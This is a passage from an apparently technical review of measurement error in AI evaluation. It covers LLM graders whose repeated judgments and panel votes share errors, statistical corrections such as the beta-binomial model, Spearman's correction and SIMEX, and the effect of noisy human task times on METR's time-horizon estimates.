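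The framework was applied to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their choices. Two months later the same annotators judged all the labels and explanations again, without knowing who had written them.

Chew and colleagues first counted any departure from the consensus label as an error. Under this definition, differences between items made up about 80 percent of the variance that their model attributed to items, annotators and rounds. The odds of an error were nine times higher for ambiguous items, but this figure is partly circular because they used the annotations to decide which items were ambiguous.

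They then counted an error only when annotators rejected their own earlier label. The variance between items fell almost to zero, and the variance between annotators rose from 0.09 to 1.41, though the last figure is rough because there were only four annotators. Still, the same data make error look like a property of the sentences under the first definition and of the annotators under the second. Neither definition detects a mistake that all four annotators made and later reaffirmed, because that label matches both the consensus and each annotator's considered view.

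### Classroom ratings that looked better than human

Ratings of teaching quality are far less reliable than essay scores. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) used ratings from trained experts who watched videos of mathematics lessons in US elementary schools and rated 13 aspects of the teaching. The correlation between two experts' ratings ranged from 0.19 to 0.47, depending on the aspect. Hardy trained a family of small language models, called encoders, to predict the ratings from lesson transcripts. The correlation between the models' predictions and a randomly chosen expert's ratings ranged from 0.33 to 0.57, and on all 13 aspects it was higher than the correlation between experts.

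Agreeing with an expert more closely than two experts agree with each other is an easier test for a model than it seems. If errors are independent, the correlation between two equally reliable experts is their reliability ratio, R, and the correlation between an expert and a model is √R times the model's correlation with the true score. The model therefore exceeds the experts' agreement whenever its correlation with the true score exceeds √R. For the quality of a teacher's explanations, the experts' correlation was 0.27, so √R is 0.52. A model could exceed the experts' agreement while accounting for little more than a quarter of the variance in true scores.

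Hardy's stricter tests gave mixed results. One estimated how much of the variance in ratings came from lasting differences between teachers, rather than from the particular lesson, the part of the lesson or the rater.

| Aspect of teaching | Correlation between experts | Correlation of encoders with an expert | Experts' variance due to lasting teacher differences | Encoders' variance due to lasting teacher differences |
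|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 0.27 | 0.46 | 15% | 0% |
| Correcting student errors | 0.32 | 0.46 | 13% | 10% |
| Student questions and reasoning | 0.29 | 0.39 | 14% | 9% |
| Imprecise language | 0.28 | 0.41 | 9% | 15% |

The encoders do better in every comparison of correlations but worse in three of the four comparisons of teacher variance. Hardy suspects that for explanations they had learned speech patterns that accompany high ratings but are not specific to good explaining. The teacher variance test treats changes from lesson to lesson as noise. That suits a school evaluating a teacher, but a model that does poorly on the test might still rate individual lessons well.

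Another test compared an expert's rating of one lesson with a model's rating of a different lesson by the same teacher, so that a misleading feature of a single lesson could not raise both ratings. Hardy applied Spearman's correction to the correlations. Most of the encoders' corrected values reached 1.0, but the value for explanations did not. These values deserve little weight because the correction can be very large. For ratings of correcting student errors, it divides by the square root of 0.13 × 0.10, which multiplies the observed correlation by almost nine. Hardy also warns that a corrected correlation of 1.0 need not mean perfect agreement, because the errors may not be random.

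The encoders shared some errors. On the aspect that experts agreed about least, all of the encoders were biased against Black teachers. Fewer than 1 percent of the training labels for this aspect had the highest rating, and Hardy thinks the encoders overfitted to a small and possibly biased set of examples. Averaging the encoders' scores would have made them more stable but would not have removed the bias.

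Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 large language models, including DeepSeek-R1, rate transcripts from the same collection of lessons. They compared ratings with how much each teacher's students improved on tests, after adjusting for earlier achievement and other factors. Models whose ratings were closer to the experts' were not correspondingly better at identifying the classes that learned more, and in many cases were worse. Keeping only the ratings on which three models agreed often made the relation with learning even worse.

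Test gains are themselves a noisy measure of teaching. That noise would pull the relations toward zero, but would make them negative only by chance. Hardy and Kim found that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only about 15 percent of the variation in error, so an evaluator could not count on removing the problem by repeating the ratings with a different prompt.

### Asking the same model ten times

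Many evaluators run an AI grader several times on each item and take the majority verdict or the average. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much this helps. Seven open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judged whether responses to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. The responses included 150 from a balanced set, about half of them correct, and 100 from a harder set. Each model judged each response ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 judgments.

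The models mostly repeated their earlier judgments. Zhang and Martinez used human labels to separate correct responses from incorrect ones, then calculated the correlation between repeated judgments within each group. This gives the correlation between errors, which is needed to calculate the effective number of graders. On the balanced set it ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Under the standard prompt, Zhang and Martinez estimate that going from ten judgments to twenty would raise the effective number only from 1.81 to 1.89 for the least repetitive model and from 1.116 to 1.123 for the most repetitive one.

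At the median correlation, an analyst who treated the ten judgments as independent would report a standard error about 2.7 times too small. Larger models were not consistently less repetitive. The smallest model had the highest correlation under the standard prompt, and a model with 26 billion parameters had the second highest. One prompt also included a question about how difficult each item was, but the models' answers explained at most 35 percent of the excess variation between items, and usually much less.

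#### Why a standard latent class model fails

Repetition of this kind also misleads latent class models, which estimate a grader's error rates without true labels. Suppose a judge evaluates each response ten times and is wrong about a fifth of the responses, but always gives the same verdict on the same response. Every response then receives either zero or ten acceptances. If the judgments were independent, a judge with that error rate would produce many split counts, such as eight to two. A model that assumes independence therefore estimates that the judge almost never errs, and the judge's mistakes distort the model's estimate of the share of responses that are correct.

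In all 42 settings that Zhang and Martinez tested (seven models, three prompts and two sets of items), the standard model underestimated the total error rate, which is the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates, by a median of 0.31. Its 95 percent intervals for the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong responses that the judge accepts, never contained the value calculated from human labels.

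#### The beta-binomial remedy

Their alternative gives each response its own probability of acceptance. These probabilities vary around the false acceptance rate for wrong responses and around one minus the false rejection rate for correct ones. Each set follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. One additional parameter, the correlation between judgments of the same response, determines how widely the probabilities vary. The number of acceptances then follows a beta-binomial distribution.

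The model has four unknowns: the share of correct responses, the two error rates and the correlation. Four judgments per response give five possible counts, from zero to four acceptances, and therefore four independent shares to match. That looks like enough, but the equations can have two valid solutions. Zhang and Martinez give this example, in which both columns produce exactly the same distribution of counts:

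| | Solution 1 | Solution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 50% | 25% |
| Wrong responses accepted | 15% | 38% |
| Correct responses rejected | 10% | 5% |
| Correlation between judgments | 0.50 | 0.71 |

A fifth judgment distinguishes the two. Zhang and Martinez prove that five judgments are enough for almost all values of the four unknowns, if the judge accepts correct responses more often than wrong ones. If the correlation is exactly one, no number of judgments is enough, because every judgment after the first is a copy of the first.

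On the balanced set, the new 95 percent intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the human-label value in 19 of 21 settings, or 90 percent, and the intervals for the share of correct responses did so equally often. The intervals had to be about twelve times wider to reach this coverage. Those for the false acceptance rate spanned 53 percentage points on average, so they excluded few possible values.

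Coverage on the harder set was 57 percent. Seven of the nine misses came from settings where the judge had no reference answer and accepted wrong responses at least as often as correct ones. The method assumes that the judge accepts correct responses more often, and the unlabeled judgments cannot show when this assumption is false.

The remedy also works less well when a judge's repeated judgments of the same item are more strongly correlated. In simulations with a total error rate of 0.25 and ten judgments per item, the beta-binomial model underestimated that rate by 0.02 when the correlation was 0.5, by 0.10 when it was 0.75, and by 0.19 when it was 0.9. Under the standard prompt, six of the seven real judges had correlations above 0.7 on the balanced set. Majority voting did no better, and at a correlation of 0.9 the majority of ten simulated judgments was about as accurate as a single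 judgment.

Without labels, if the judge accepts a wrong response and a correct one ten times each, only the assumed shape of the beta distribution distinguishes them. More judgments give a more precise estimate of each response's acceptance probability but no further evidence about which responses are correct.

Zhang and Martinez do not claim that their correlations apply to other tasks or to proprietary models. They also treated the human labels as true, although they found some hard to adjudicate. If a label is wrong and a judge is consistently right, the judge appears to make the same mistake ten times. Label errors may therefore have inflated the measured correlations somewhat.

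### When to correct a correlation

Repeated measurements may estimate reliability too poorly to be useful, even when their errors are independent. For this reason, Spearman's correction gave Li and Ni impossible correlations in 70 of their 100 image classes. They proved that the correction's mean squared error is infinite, even if the observed correlation and the reliabilities come from separate training runs.

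The proof concerns cases where both estimated reliabilities are positive, since otherwise the formula may not give a real number. The square of the corrected correlation is the square of the observed correlation divided by the product of the two estimated reliabilities. Each estimated reliability is below 1, so dropping one from the denominator can only make the result smaller. It is therefore enough to show that the average of the reciprocal of the remaining reliability is infinite.

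In a finite sample, the probability that that estimate falls in a small interval just above zero is at least proportional to the interval's width. An estimate between 0.001 and 0.01 is about a tenth as likely as one between 0.01 and 0.1, but its reciprocal is ten times as large, so the two intervals contribute about equally to the average reciprocal. Each further tenfold step toward zero contributes about the same amount, and there are infinitely many steps, so the total is infinite.

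Using separate runs does not help, because the observed correlation is then no smaller than usual when the estimated reliability is tiny. The true correlation lies between -1 and 1, so if the average square of the estimate is infinite, its mean squared error is too.

An evaluator with many items and reliable scores can ignore this result, because the chance of an estimate near zero falls exponentially as the number of items grows. The problem matters in practice when there are few items and reliability is low, and cutting impossible values back to 1 or −1 does not remove it. In a simulation with 50 items, reliabilities of 0.2 and a true correlation of 0.4, the formula with this cutoff had a mean squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 for the uncorrected correlation.

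The significance test in Li and Ni's rule compares the differences between items with the differences between readings of the same item. If either reliability fails the test, the analyst reports the uncorrected correlation and notes that no correction was possible. If both pass, the analyst uses cautious upper estimates of the reliabilities in the divisor, which keeps the correction small. With 50 items and three readings each, the rule multiplies a correlation by at most 2.12.

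In the simulation with 50 items, the rule made no correction 87 percent of the time and performed about as well as never correcting. With 500 items, it made no correction 12 percent of the time and more than halved the mean squared error, from 0.105 to 0.048. The rule is too conservative when the true correlation is high. With 50 items and a true correlation of 0.8, its error was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for a less conservative method. When the rule makes no correction, the observed correlation remains too low, and the lack of a correction is not evidence that the true relation is weak.

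The rule also assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. When Li and Ni took both image scores from the same training run, the errors had a correlation of 0.28. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimated correlation by 0.15. Li and Ni avoided this by taking the two scores from different runs. Using a different run removes an error specific to one run, but not an error that recurs in every run on the same data.

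### Which settings to average over

Rerunning an evaluation does not always produce a new measurement. Li and Ni scored language models by the answer option the model gave the highest probability, which never changes when the prompt stays the same. A reliability calculated from identical reruns would be 1, but meaningless. They instead varied the prompt, combining four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options.

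Averaging over prompts makes sense only for features that the evaluator regards as interchangeable, which Li and Ni call replicates. Other features, which they call protocols, change what the evaluation measures, so they analyze each protocol separately. They classify a feature by whether the reported result names its setting. The number of solved examples in the prompt is a protocol because researchers report "two-shot accuracy", meaning accuracy with two such examples, while wording is a replicate because nobody reports "accuracy with the second wording". The analyst has to make this choice before seeing the results.

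Changing the number of examples in the prompt can reverse a ranking. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points with no examples and lost by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two protocols puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Li and Ni compared 270 pairs of models across four benchmarks and found 16 such reversals. In 15 of them, averaging the protocols produced a single winner.

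In simulated benchmarks with stable rankings, analyzing protocols separately identified the right winner for 89.5 percent of pairs, while averaging across them found a winner for nearly all pairs. Li and Ni still prefer to separate settings when in doubt, because unnecessary separation only makes differences harder to detect, whereas unjustified averaging can lead to choosing a winner that loses under one of the protocols.

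Fifteen of the 16 reversals involve Llama-3.2-3B, so they are weaker evidence of a general problem than 16 reversals spread across models would be. On ARC-Easy, that model's average accuracy fell from 88.5 percent without examples to 67.7 percent with two. Li and Ni had placed the examples in the same message as the question. When they instead presented the examples as earlier turns of a conversation, the model's two-shot accuracy rose to 89 percent. The 16 combinations of wording and answer order could not have revealed this effect, because all of them placed the examples in the same message as the question.

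## Noisy human task times in METR's time-horizon estimates

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. An agent with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. People take very different amounts of time to complete the same task, so its recorded length contains measurement error. Tasks that take people equally long can also differ in difficulty for an AI agent, which corresponds to equation error in Fuller's model. In 2026, METR's researchers and outside analysts publicly debated how to handle both kinds of error.

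### From task results to a time horizon

Most of the estimates in the debate come from a suite of 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. After METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, 31 of the tasks took people eight hours or longer. An automatic scorer decides whether an agent has solved a task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR sets a task's length by paying professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. A geometric mean is an average on a logarithmic scale, so one very slow person affects it less than they would affect an ordinary average. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR lacked enough valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

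METR runs each agent several times on every task and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. If t is the human time,

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

METR estimates h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. A larger β means success falls faster as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80 percent horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest measured horizon in March 2026, h was about 12 hours and β about 0.6, so its 80 percent horizon was about 70 minutes.

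METR doesn't describe its method in Fuller's terms, so this mapping is an interpretation. The true predictor x is the logarithm of the average time skilled people would take on a task, and X is the logarithm of the time METR recorded. The outcome is the agent's log-odds of success, the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of success to its chance of failure, which METR's curve models as a linear function of X. The equation error q is whatever makes a task easier or harder for the agent than other tasks of the same length, and the luck of a single run corresponds to w. METR also uses the imperfectly measured task times as the scale for reporting the agent's ability.

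The equation error is large. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined its chances, nearly all of these tasks would have produced mixed results. Across 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's repeated runs on the same task all had the same outcome 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent predicted by a model in which only length matters.

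### How far off the recorded times are

In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), Alexander Barry estimated the noise in human task times from tasks that several people had completed. Barry assumed that each person's time equals the task's true length multiplied by a random factor. About 80 percent of single timings were within a factor of 3 of the true length. Barry also checked researchers' estimates of task length on tasks that people had completed, and about 80 percent were within a factor of 4.

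In natural-log units, these errors have a standard deviation of 0.78 for a single timing and 1.05 for a researcher's estimate. They matter little for the suite as a whole, because its tasks range from about one second to nearly 30 hours. If true lengths were spread evenly over that range on the log scale, the reliability ratio would be 0.95 for a single timing and 0.91 for a researcher's estimate. If they were spread the same way over only 2 to 30 hours, the ratios would be 0.50 and 0.36.

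Tasks of that length determine where a strong agent starts to fail, but METR has timings for few of the longest ones. In an online discussion in early 2026, Barry estimated that about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had timings.

These figures help explain why the problem became more pressing as models improved. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa wrote in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that adding random noise to the human task times had barely changed the original results. In March, Barry likewise found no substantial effect on the 50 percent horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, but the effect could be large for Opus 4.6.

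### SIMEX

Dividing by the reliability ratio corrects the slope of a straight line, but it is not exact for a logistic curve. Barry instead used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". The analyst adds more noise to the data, measures how the result changes, and extrapolates back to estimate the result without noise.

For example, in the corn data, the nitrogen readings have an error variance of 57 and give a slope of 0.344. Adding random noise with another 57 of variance lowers the slope to 0.290 on average, and adding 114 lowers it to 0.250. If λ is the added variance as a multiple of the original error variance, the average slope is close to 104.88 / (304.85 + 57λ). Removing the original noise corresponds to λ = −1, which gives 0.423, the same as Fuller's correction.

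An analyst who didn't know this formula would have to guess the shape of the curve. An exponential curve through the first two slopes would give 0.408 at λ = −1, and a straight line would give 0.398. SIMEX also needs the size of the original noise, as Fuller's correction does.

For the time horizons, Barry proceeded as follows:

1. Set the size of the existing noise. The logarithm of a recorded time has an error variance of 0.78²/n if n people completed the task, and 1.05² if a researcher estimated the time. Barry assumed no noise for a group of very short tasks, which METR had timed differently.
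2. Choose a value of λ and make 200 copies of the dataset, each with extra random noise whose variance is λ times the existing one.
3. Fit the logistic curve to each copy, and divide the resulting horizon by the original horizon.
4. Repeat for other values of λ, and fit a curve of the form exp(cλ) to the ratios.
5. Set λ to −1, which means multiplying the original horizon by exp(−c).

For Opus 4.6, this correction cut the 50 percent horizon by 36 percent, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80 percent horizon by 9 percent, to 1 hour 16 minutes. The horizons move in opposite directions because timing noise flattens the curve, as attenuation does to a straight line. The corrected horizons imply a β of about 0.77 instead of 0.6. The original and corrected curves cross at roughly 100 minutes, where both give a success probability of about 76 percent. The original curve underestimates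 success on shorter tasks and overestimates it on longer ones.

Barry warned readers not to anchor on these numbers, because SIMEX extrapolates to a noise level with no data. When Barry added about as much noise as the times already contain, the 95 percent range for the 50 percent horizon ran from no change to an increase of 150 percent. For the most capable models, Barry could not rule out any reduction between 0 and 60 percent. The noise level is also uncertain, because Barry could check researchers' estimates only on tasks that someone had completed, and those estimates may be worse for tasks that nobody has completed.

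A cruder check gave a smaller correction. Barry suspected that several of the longest tasks take at least 8 hours but less than their recorded times, and so capped every recorded time at 8 hours. This lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by 10 to 15 percent. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours, so large overestimates for a few long tasks can't be the main reason the horizons are long.

Like timing noise, AI agents' occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, because a logistic curve can fit them only by becoming shallower. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

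Fitting a single β for all the models is one way to limit this problem. That version best predicted results on held-out tasks, and SIMEX lowered its 50 percent horizon for Opus 4.6 by only 6 percent, to 7 hours 51 minutes. Two other versions of the curve gave corrected horizons of about 7 hours. Before correction, the four versions' estimates ranged from a little over 8 hours to 12. The correction removed much of this spread, which is some support for it, although all four versions relied on the same assumptions about the noise.

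The corrected horizons are still well inside the original margin of error. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Barry considered the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than timing noise. Excluding the public tasks, roughly 15 percent of the total, lowered Opus 4.6's uncorrected horizon by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

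### Typical tasks and random tasks

The dispute about equation error concerned the 80 percent horizon. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, February 2026) reanalyzed METR's data with an item response model, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. In this model, a task's difficulty for AI depends on the logarithm of its human time plus a random departure, which METR's curve does not include.

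With this term in the model, an 80 percent horizon can mean two things. Moss's "typical horizon" is the task length at which an AI system solves a task of average difficulty for that length 80 percent of the time. Moss's "marginal horizon", which could more plainly be called the "random-task horizon", is the length at which the system solves 80 percent of randomly chosen tasks of that length.

Suppose an agent has a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours and a β of 1, and tasks of any length come in three equally common groups. One group has average difficulty for its length. Tasks in the easy group are as easy for the agent as average tasks a twentieth as long, and tasks in the hard group are as hard as average tasks 20 times as long. (Moss found a sizable share of tasks as hard as average tasks 22 times their length.)

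| Human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on average tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on a random task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 95% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 2.5 hours | 99% | 80% | 17% | 65% |
| 35 minutes | 99.7% | 94% | 46% | 80% |

At 10 hours the easy and hard groups balance, so the two definitions give the same 50 percent horizon. They don't balance at 2.5 hours, where the agent solves 80 percent of average tasks. It can do at most 20 points better than that on the easy tasks, but it does 63 points worse on the hard ones. Its random-task 80 percent horizon is therefore only 35 minutes, compared with a typical horizon of 2.5 hours.

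In Moss's analysis the gap was even wider. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon was about 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones, while METR's published figure was about 15 minutes. Moss argued that METR was computing roughly the typical horizon and therefore overstating current ability at 80 percent success by about a factor of ten. The choice of definition also shifted Moss's average forecast for when the 80 percent horizon would reach one month, from February 2029 for typical tasks to October 2030 for random ones, assuming horizons keep growing exponentially.

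Kwa replied under the post that METR's method is closer to the random-task version. When METR fits its curve, the data points near one hour include every run on every task of about that length, easy or hard. METR never calculates an average difficulty for a given length, so it can't obtain the typical horizon. In the example above, a curve fitted to all the 2.5-hour tasks would tend toward a success rate of 65 percent, not 80. Barry agreed and added that a model without a separate term for variation in difficulty absorbs that variation into the shape of its curve.

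Moss then withdrew the claim that METR computes the typical horizon, but did so only in the comments, and the claim remains in the post's summary. Moss did not accept that METR computes the random-task horizon either, because that requires explicitly averaging over the spread of difficulty. Barry replied that METR's curve only approximates that average. Kwa and Barry are right about what the curve is fitted to, but how well it approximates the average depends on whether a logistic curve has the right shape.

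### One variance for two kinds of error

If METR's figures are already close to random-task horizons, it is puzzling that Moss's were so much shorter. Barry suggested that this is because Moss's model uses a single variance for how far a task's difficulty departs from what its recorded time predicts. A task can depart because it is unusually hard for AI or because a researcher misjudged its length. The model treats both as real differences in difficulty, which makes tasks of equal length look more varied than they are.

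Barry had built a similar model that handled timed and estimated tasks separately and calculated horizons only for the timed ones. Its 80 percent horizons for the leading models were about twice METR's, while Moss's were far below METR's. The comparison is imperfect because Barry's 50 percent horizons were also often somewhat higher than METR's, which Barry attributed partly to how the model selects its data.

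In the three-group example, the difficulties have a variance of about 6 on the logarithmic scale. Some of this could be timing noise, and here we take that part to be 1.10, Barry's figure for researchers' estimates, and hold β and the 50 percent horizon fixed. Without the noise, hard tasks are as difficult as average tasks 15 times as long, instead of 20, and the random-task 80 percent horizon is 44 minutes. Counting the noise as variation in difficulty gives 35 minutes, and removing the real variation along with the noise gives 2.5 hours.

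Kwa described the same order. Correcting for noisy times should raise METR's 80 percent horizon to the random-task figure, and also removing the variation in difficulty would raise it further, to the typical figure. Kwa and Moss agreed that the random-task figure is the right one to use. Someone who gives an agent a two-hour task may well pick a hard one, so the estimate should keep the variation in difficulty and correct only for timing errors, which don't make a task any harder for the agent.

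Moss treated the human times as exact because the public data contain only one average time per task, and warned that this could affect the horizons. Moss wrote that with one time per task, any split between timing noise and real variation would depend mostly on the analyst's prior assumptions. SAS had the same problem with one yield reading per observation. METR has the individual timings, so it can estimate the noise for tasks that several people completed, but not for tasks that nobody completed.

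Nguyen and Fithian (October 2026) explicitly define the horizon in terms of success on a random task, averaging over the spread of difficulty. Their models predicted held-out results better than METR's logistic curve with a shared β on all 12 of their measures. But Nguyen and Fithian assume the human times are accurate, so any noise in those times is still counted as variation in difficulty.

They also found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so the relation is not a straight line. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore requires much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Correcting for timing noise or estimating the spread better would not fix a model that assumes a straight line in that range.

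### Errors that all the timings share

METR's standard analysis treats each recorded human time as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in these times when estimating the horizons, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14 percent. This modest increase reflects only random errors. If METR's recorded times were all too long or too short by the typical difference between two people's times, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

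Such an error could arise in several ways, some of which would push the horizons up and others down. The people METR hires know less about a task's background than employees who do similar work every day, so METR thinks its times are probably too long. On the other hand, METR leaves failed attempts out of the average. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours, but the recorded time comes only from those who finished. Kwa defended this choice by arguing that people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but acknowledged that including failed attempts would make the estimated task times longer. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent, which is about as large as Barry's SIMEX correction for Opus 4.6 but in the opposite direction. SIMEX can't detect this kind of bias because it simulates only random errors that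 differ from task to task.

The newest models are too capable for the 228 tasks, on which METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks are harder to time, so accurate human times will probably become scarcer as horizons grow.

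The growth rate is less sensitive to timing errors than the horizons. If every recorded time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. An error that grows with task length could change it more. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the horizons of the best models would have grown faster than METR reported. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and asked METR for the records needed to do so.

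## Panels of different graders and the errors they share

Zhang and Martinez found that an AI grader asked the same question ten times mostly repeats its first answer, including any mistakes. Taking the majority verdict of several models from different companies helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

### Nine models on the same items

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families as graders, all released by the end of 2025, on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In the main dataset, MNLI, a grader reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had labeled each item, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. SNLI has the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, the grader chooses between two hypotheses. In RewardBench,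 which includes its own answer key, the grader chooses the better of two chatbot responses.

On MNLI, the graders' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391, so by the effective-number formula the nine graders were worth 2.18 independent ones. Kohli also simulated what majority voting would achieve if each grader kept its own error rates but voted independently. The simulation accounted for differences in item difficulty by using separate error rates for items on which people disagreed little, moderately or a lot.

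| Dataset | Error correlation | Effective number of graders | Best single grader | Panel of nine | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Adding graders helped little. On MNLI, five graders were worth 1.96 independent graders, and a panel of graders this similar can't be worth more than about 2.6, however many it has. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Telling the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456.

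More complex voting methods did not help much either. Dawid and Skene's procedure lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7 percent, probably because it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. Weighting each vote by the grader's accuracy, which requires the answer key, raised the panel's accuracy to 72.2 percent. Across the four datasets, neither method closed more than 11 percent of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy. Weights based on the error correlations closed 21 percent of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI.

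Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. Pairs from the same family had an error correlation of about 0.44 on MNLI, against 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. The family effect was larger in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops. The correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, and the 21 graders were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. That panel still beat every one of its members, so voting can help even when the effective number of graders is low. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested a vote of twelve models on medical exam questions. The vote was right 88.0 percent of the time, against 88.3 percent for the best single model and 89.4 percent for the best committee of four, picked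 with hindsight.

An evaluator without an answer key would not know which grader is best, so a panel may still be the safer choice. But these results rule out treating nine votes as nine independent pieces of evidence. On the 319 MNLI items where all nine of Kohli's graders agreed, their answer differed from the reference 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent expected from independent graders.

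### The human comparison

Kohli gives human annotators an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, roughly twice that of the models, and suggests that the problem is specific to AI graders. But the human figures come from simulated panels, for which Kohli drew ten labels per item from the pooled labels of the 100 annotators, treating the annotators as interchangeable. Each simulated annotator therefore combines labels from different people across items, which removes any habits that two real people share from item to item.

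The reference also favors the humans because it is the label most of them chose. If most people misread a sentence, most of the simulated annotators count as correct, and a model that reads it correctly counts as wrong. People may well make more varied mistakes than models do, but this comparison can't establish that. A study would need to have the same individuals label all the items and use a reference that does not come from them.

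### Shared wrong answers in hundreds of models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied far more models and used a different measure, which was how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. When both models in one HELM pair, from Google and the company Writer, were wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

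A shared developer raised agreement in errors by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 points on HELM. A shared architecture raised it by 7.6 points on the Hugging Face data. After adjusting for these factors, more accurate models still agreed more in their errors. If that pattern holds, panels of more accurate graders will be less diverse.

Some of this agreement could come from the difficulty of the questions. Two models that both get the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong will make errors together even if they have nothing else in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) allowed for this by reanalyzing data from the same two leaderboards with an item response model. The excess correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

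However, the adjustment is hard to interpret because the difficulty estimates come from the same models' answers. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models looked unrelated because the method attributed their shared errors to hard questions. Correlations appeared as they added more varied models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough description of the items can make any pattern of answers look independent. On the Hugging Face data, they take it as evidence of real similarity that models still clustered by developer and model family instead of by subject matter.

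An evaluator doesn't need to know why graders share errors to measure how much a panel improves on a single grader. Nine graders that all fail on the same items are no better than one on those items. The reason does matter for choosing a remedy, because adding a less similar model can help with mistakes learned from shared training data, but not with questions that every model gets wrong.

### Graders that resemble the system

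Errors that graders share with each other make a panel less precise, but errors they share with the system under evaluation do more harm because they make the system look better than it is. The second effect is the covariance term in the squared-error identity, and adding more graders of the same kind does not reduce it.

Label errors that affect all systems equally mostly cancel when the systems are compared. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) simulated this for a coding benchmark with 15 percent of its labels corrupted. Assuming that each model had its own set of bad labels overstated the uncertainty in the difference between two models' scores by a factor of 1.8 to 3. The errors don't cancel, and the ranking can reverse, if one system repeats the reference's mistakes more often than the other.

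Kim and colleagues found such unequal effects when they used leading models' answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each grader overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. Such a grader is therefore least suitable for the systems evaluators most want to measure, which are those that may be more accurate than the grader.

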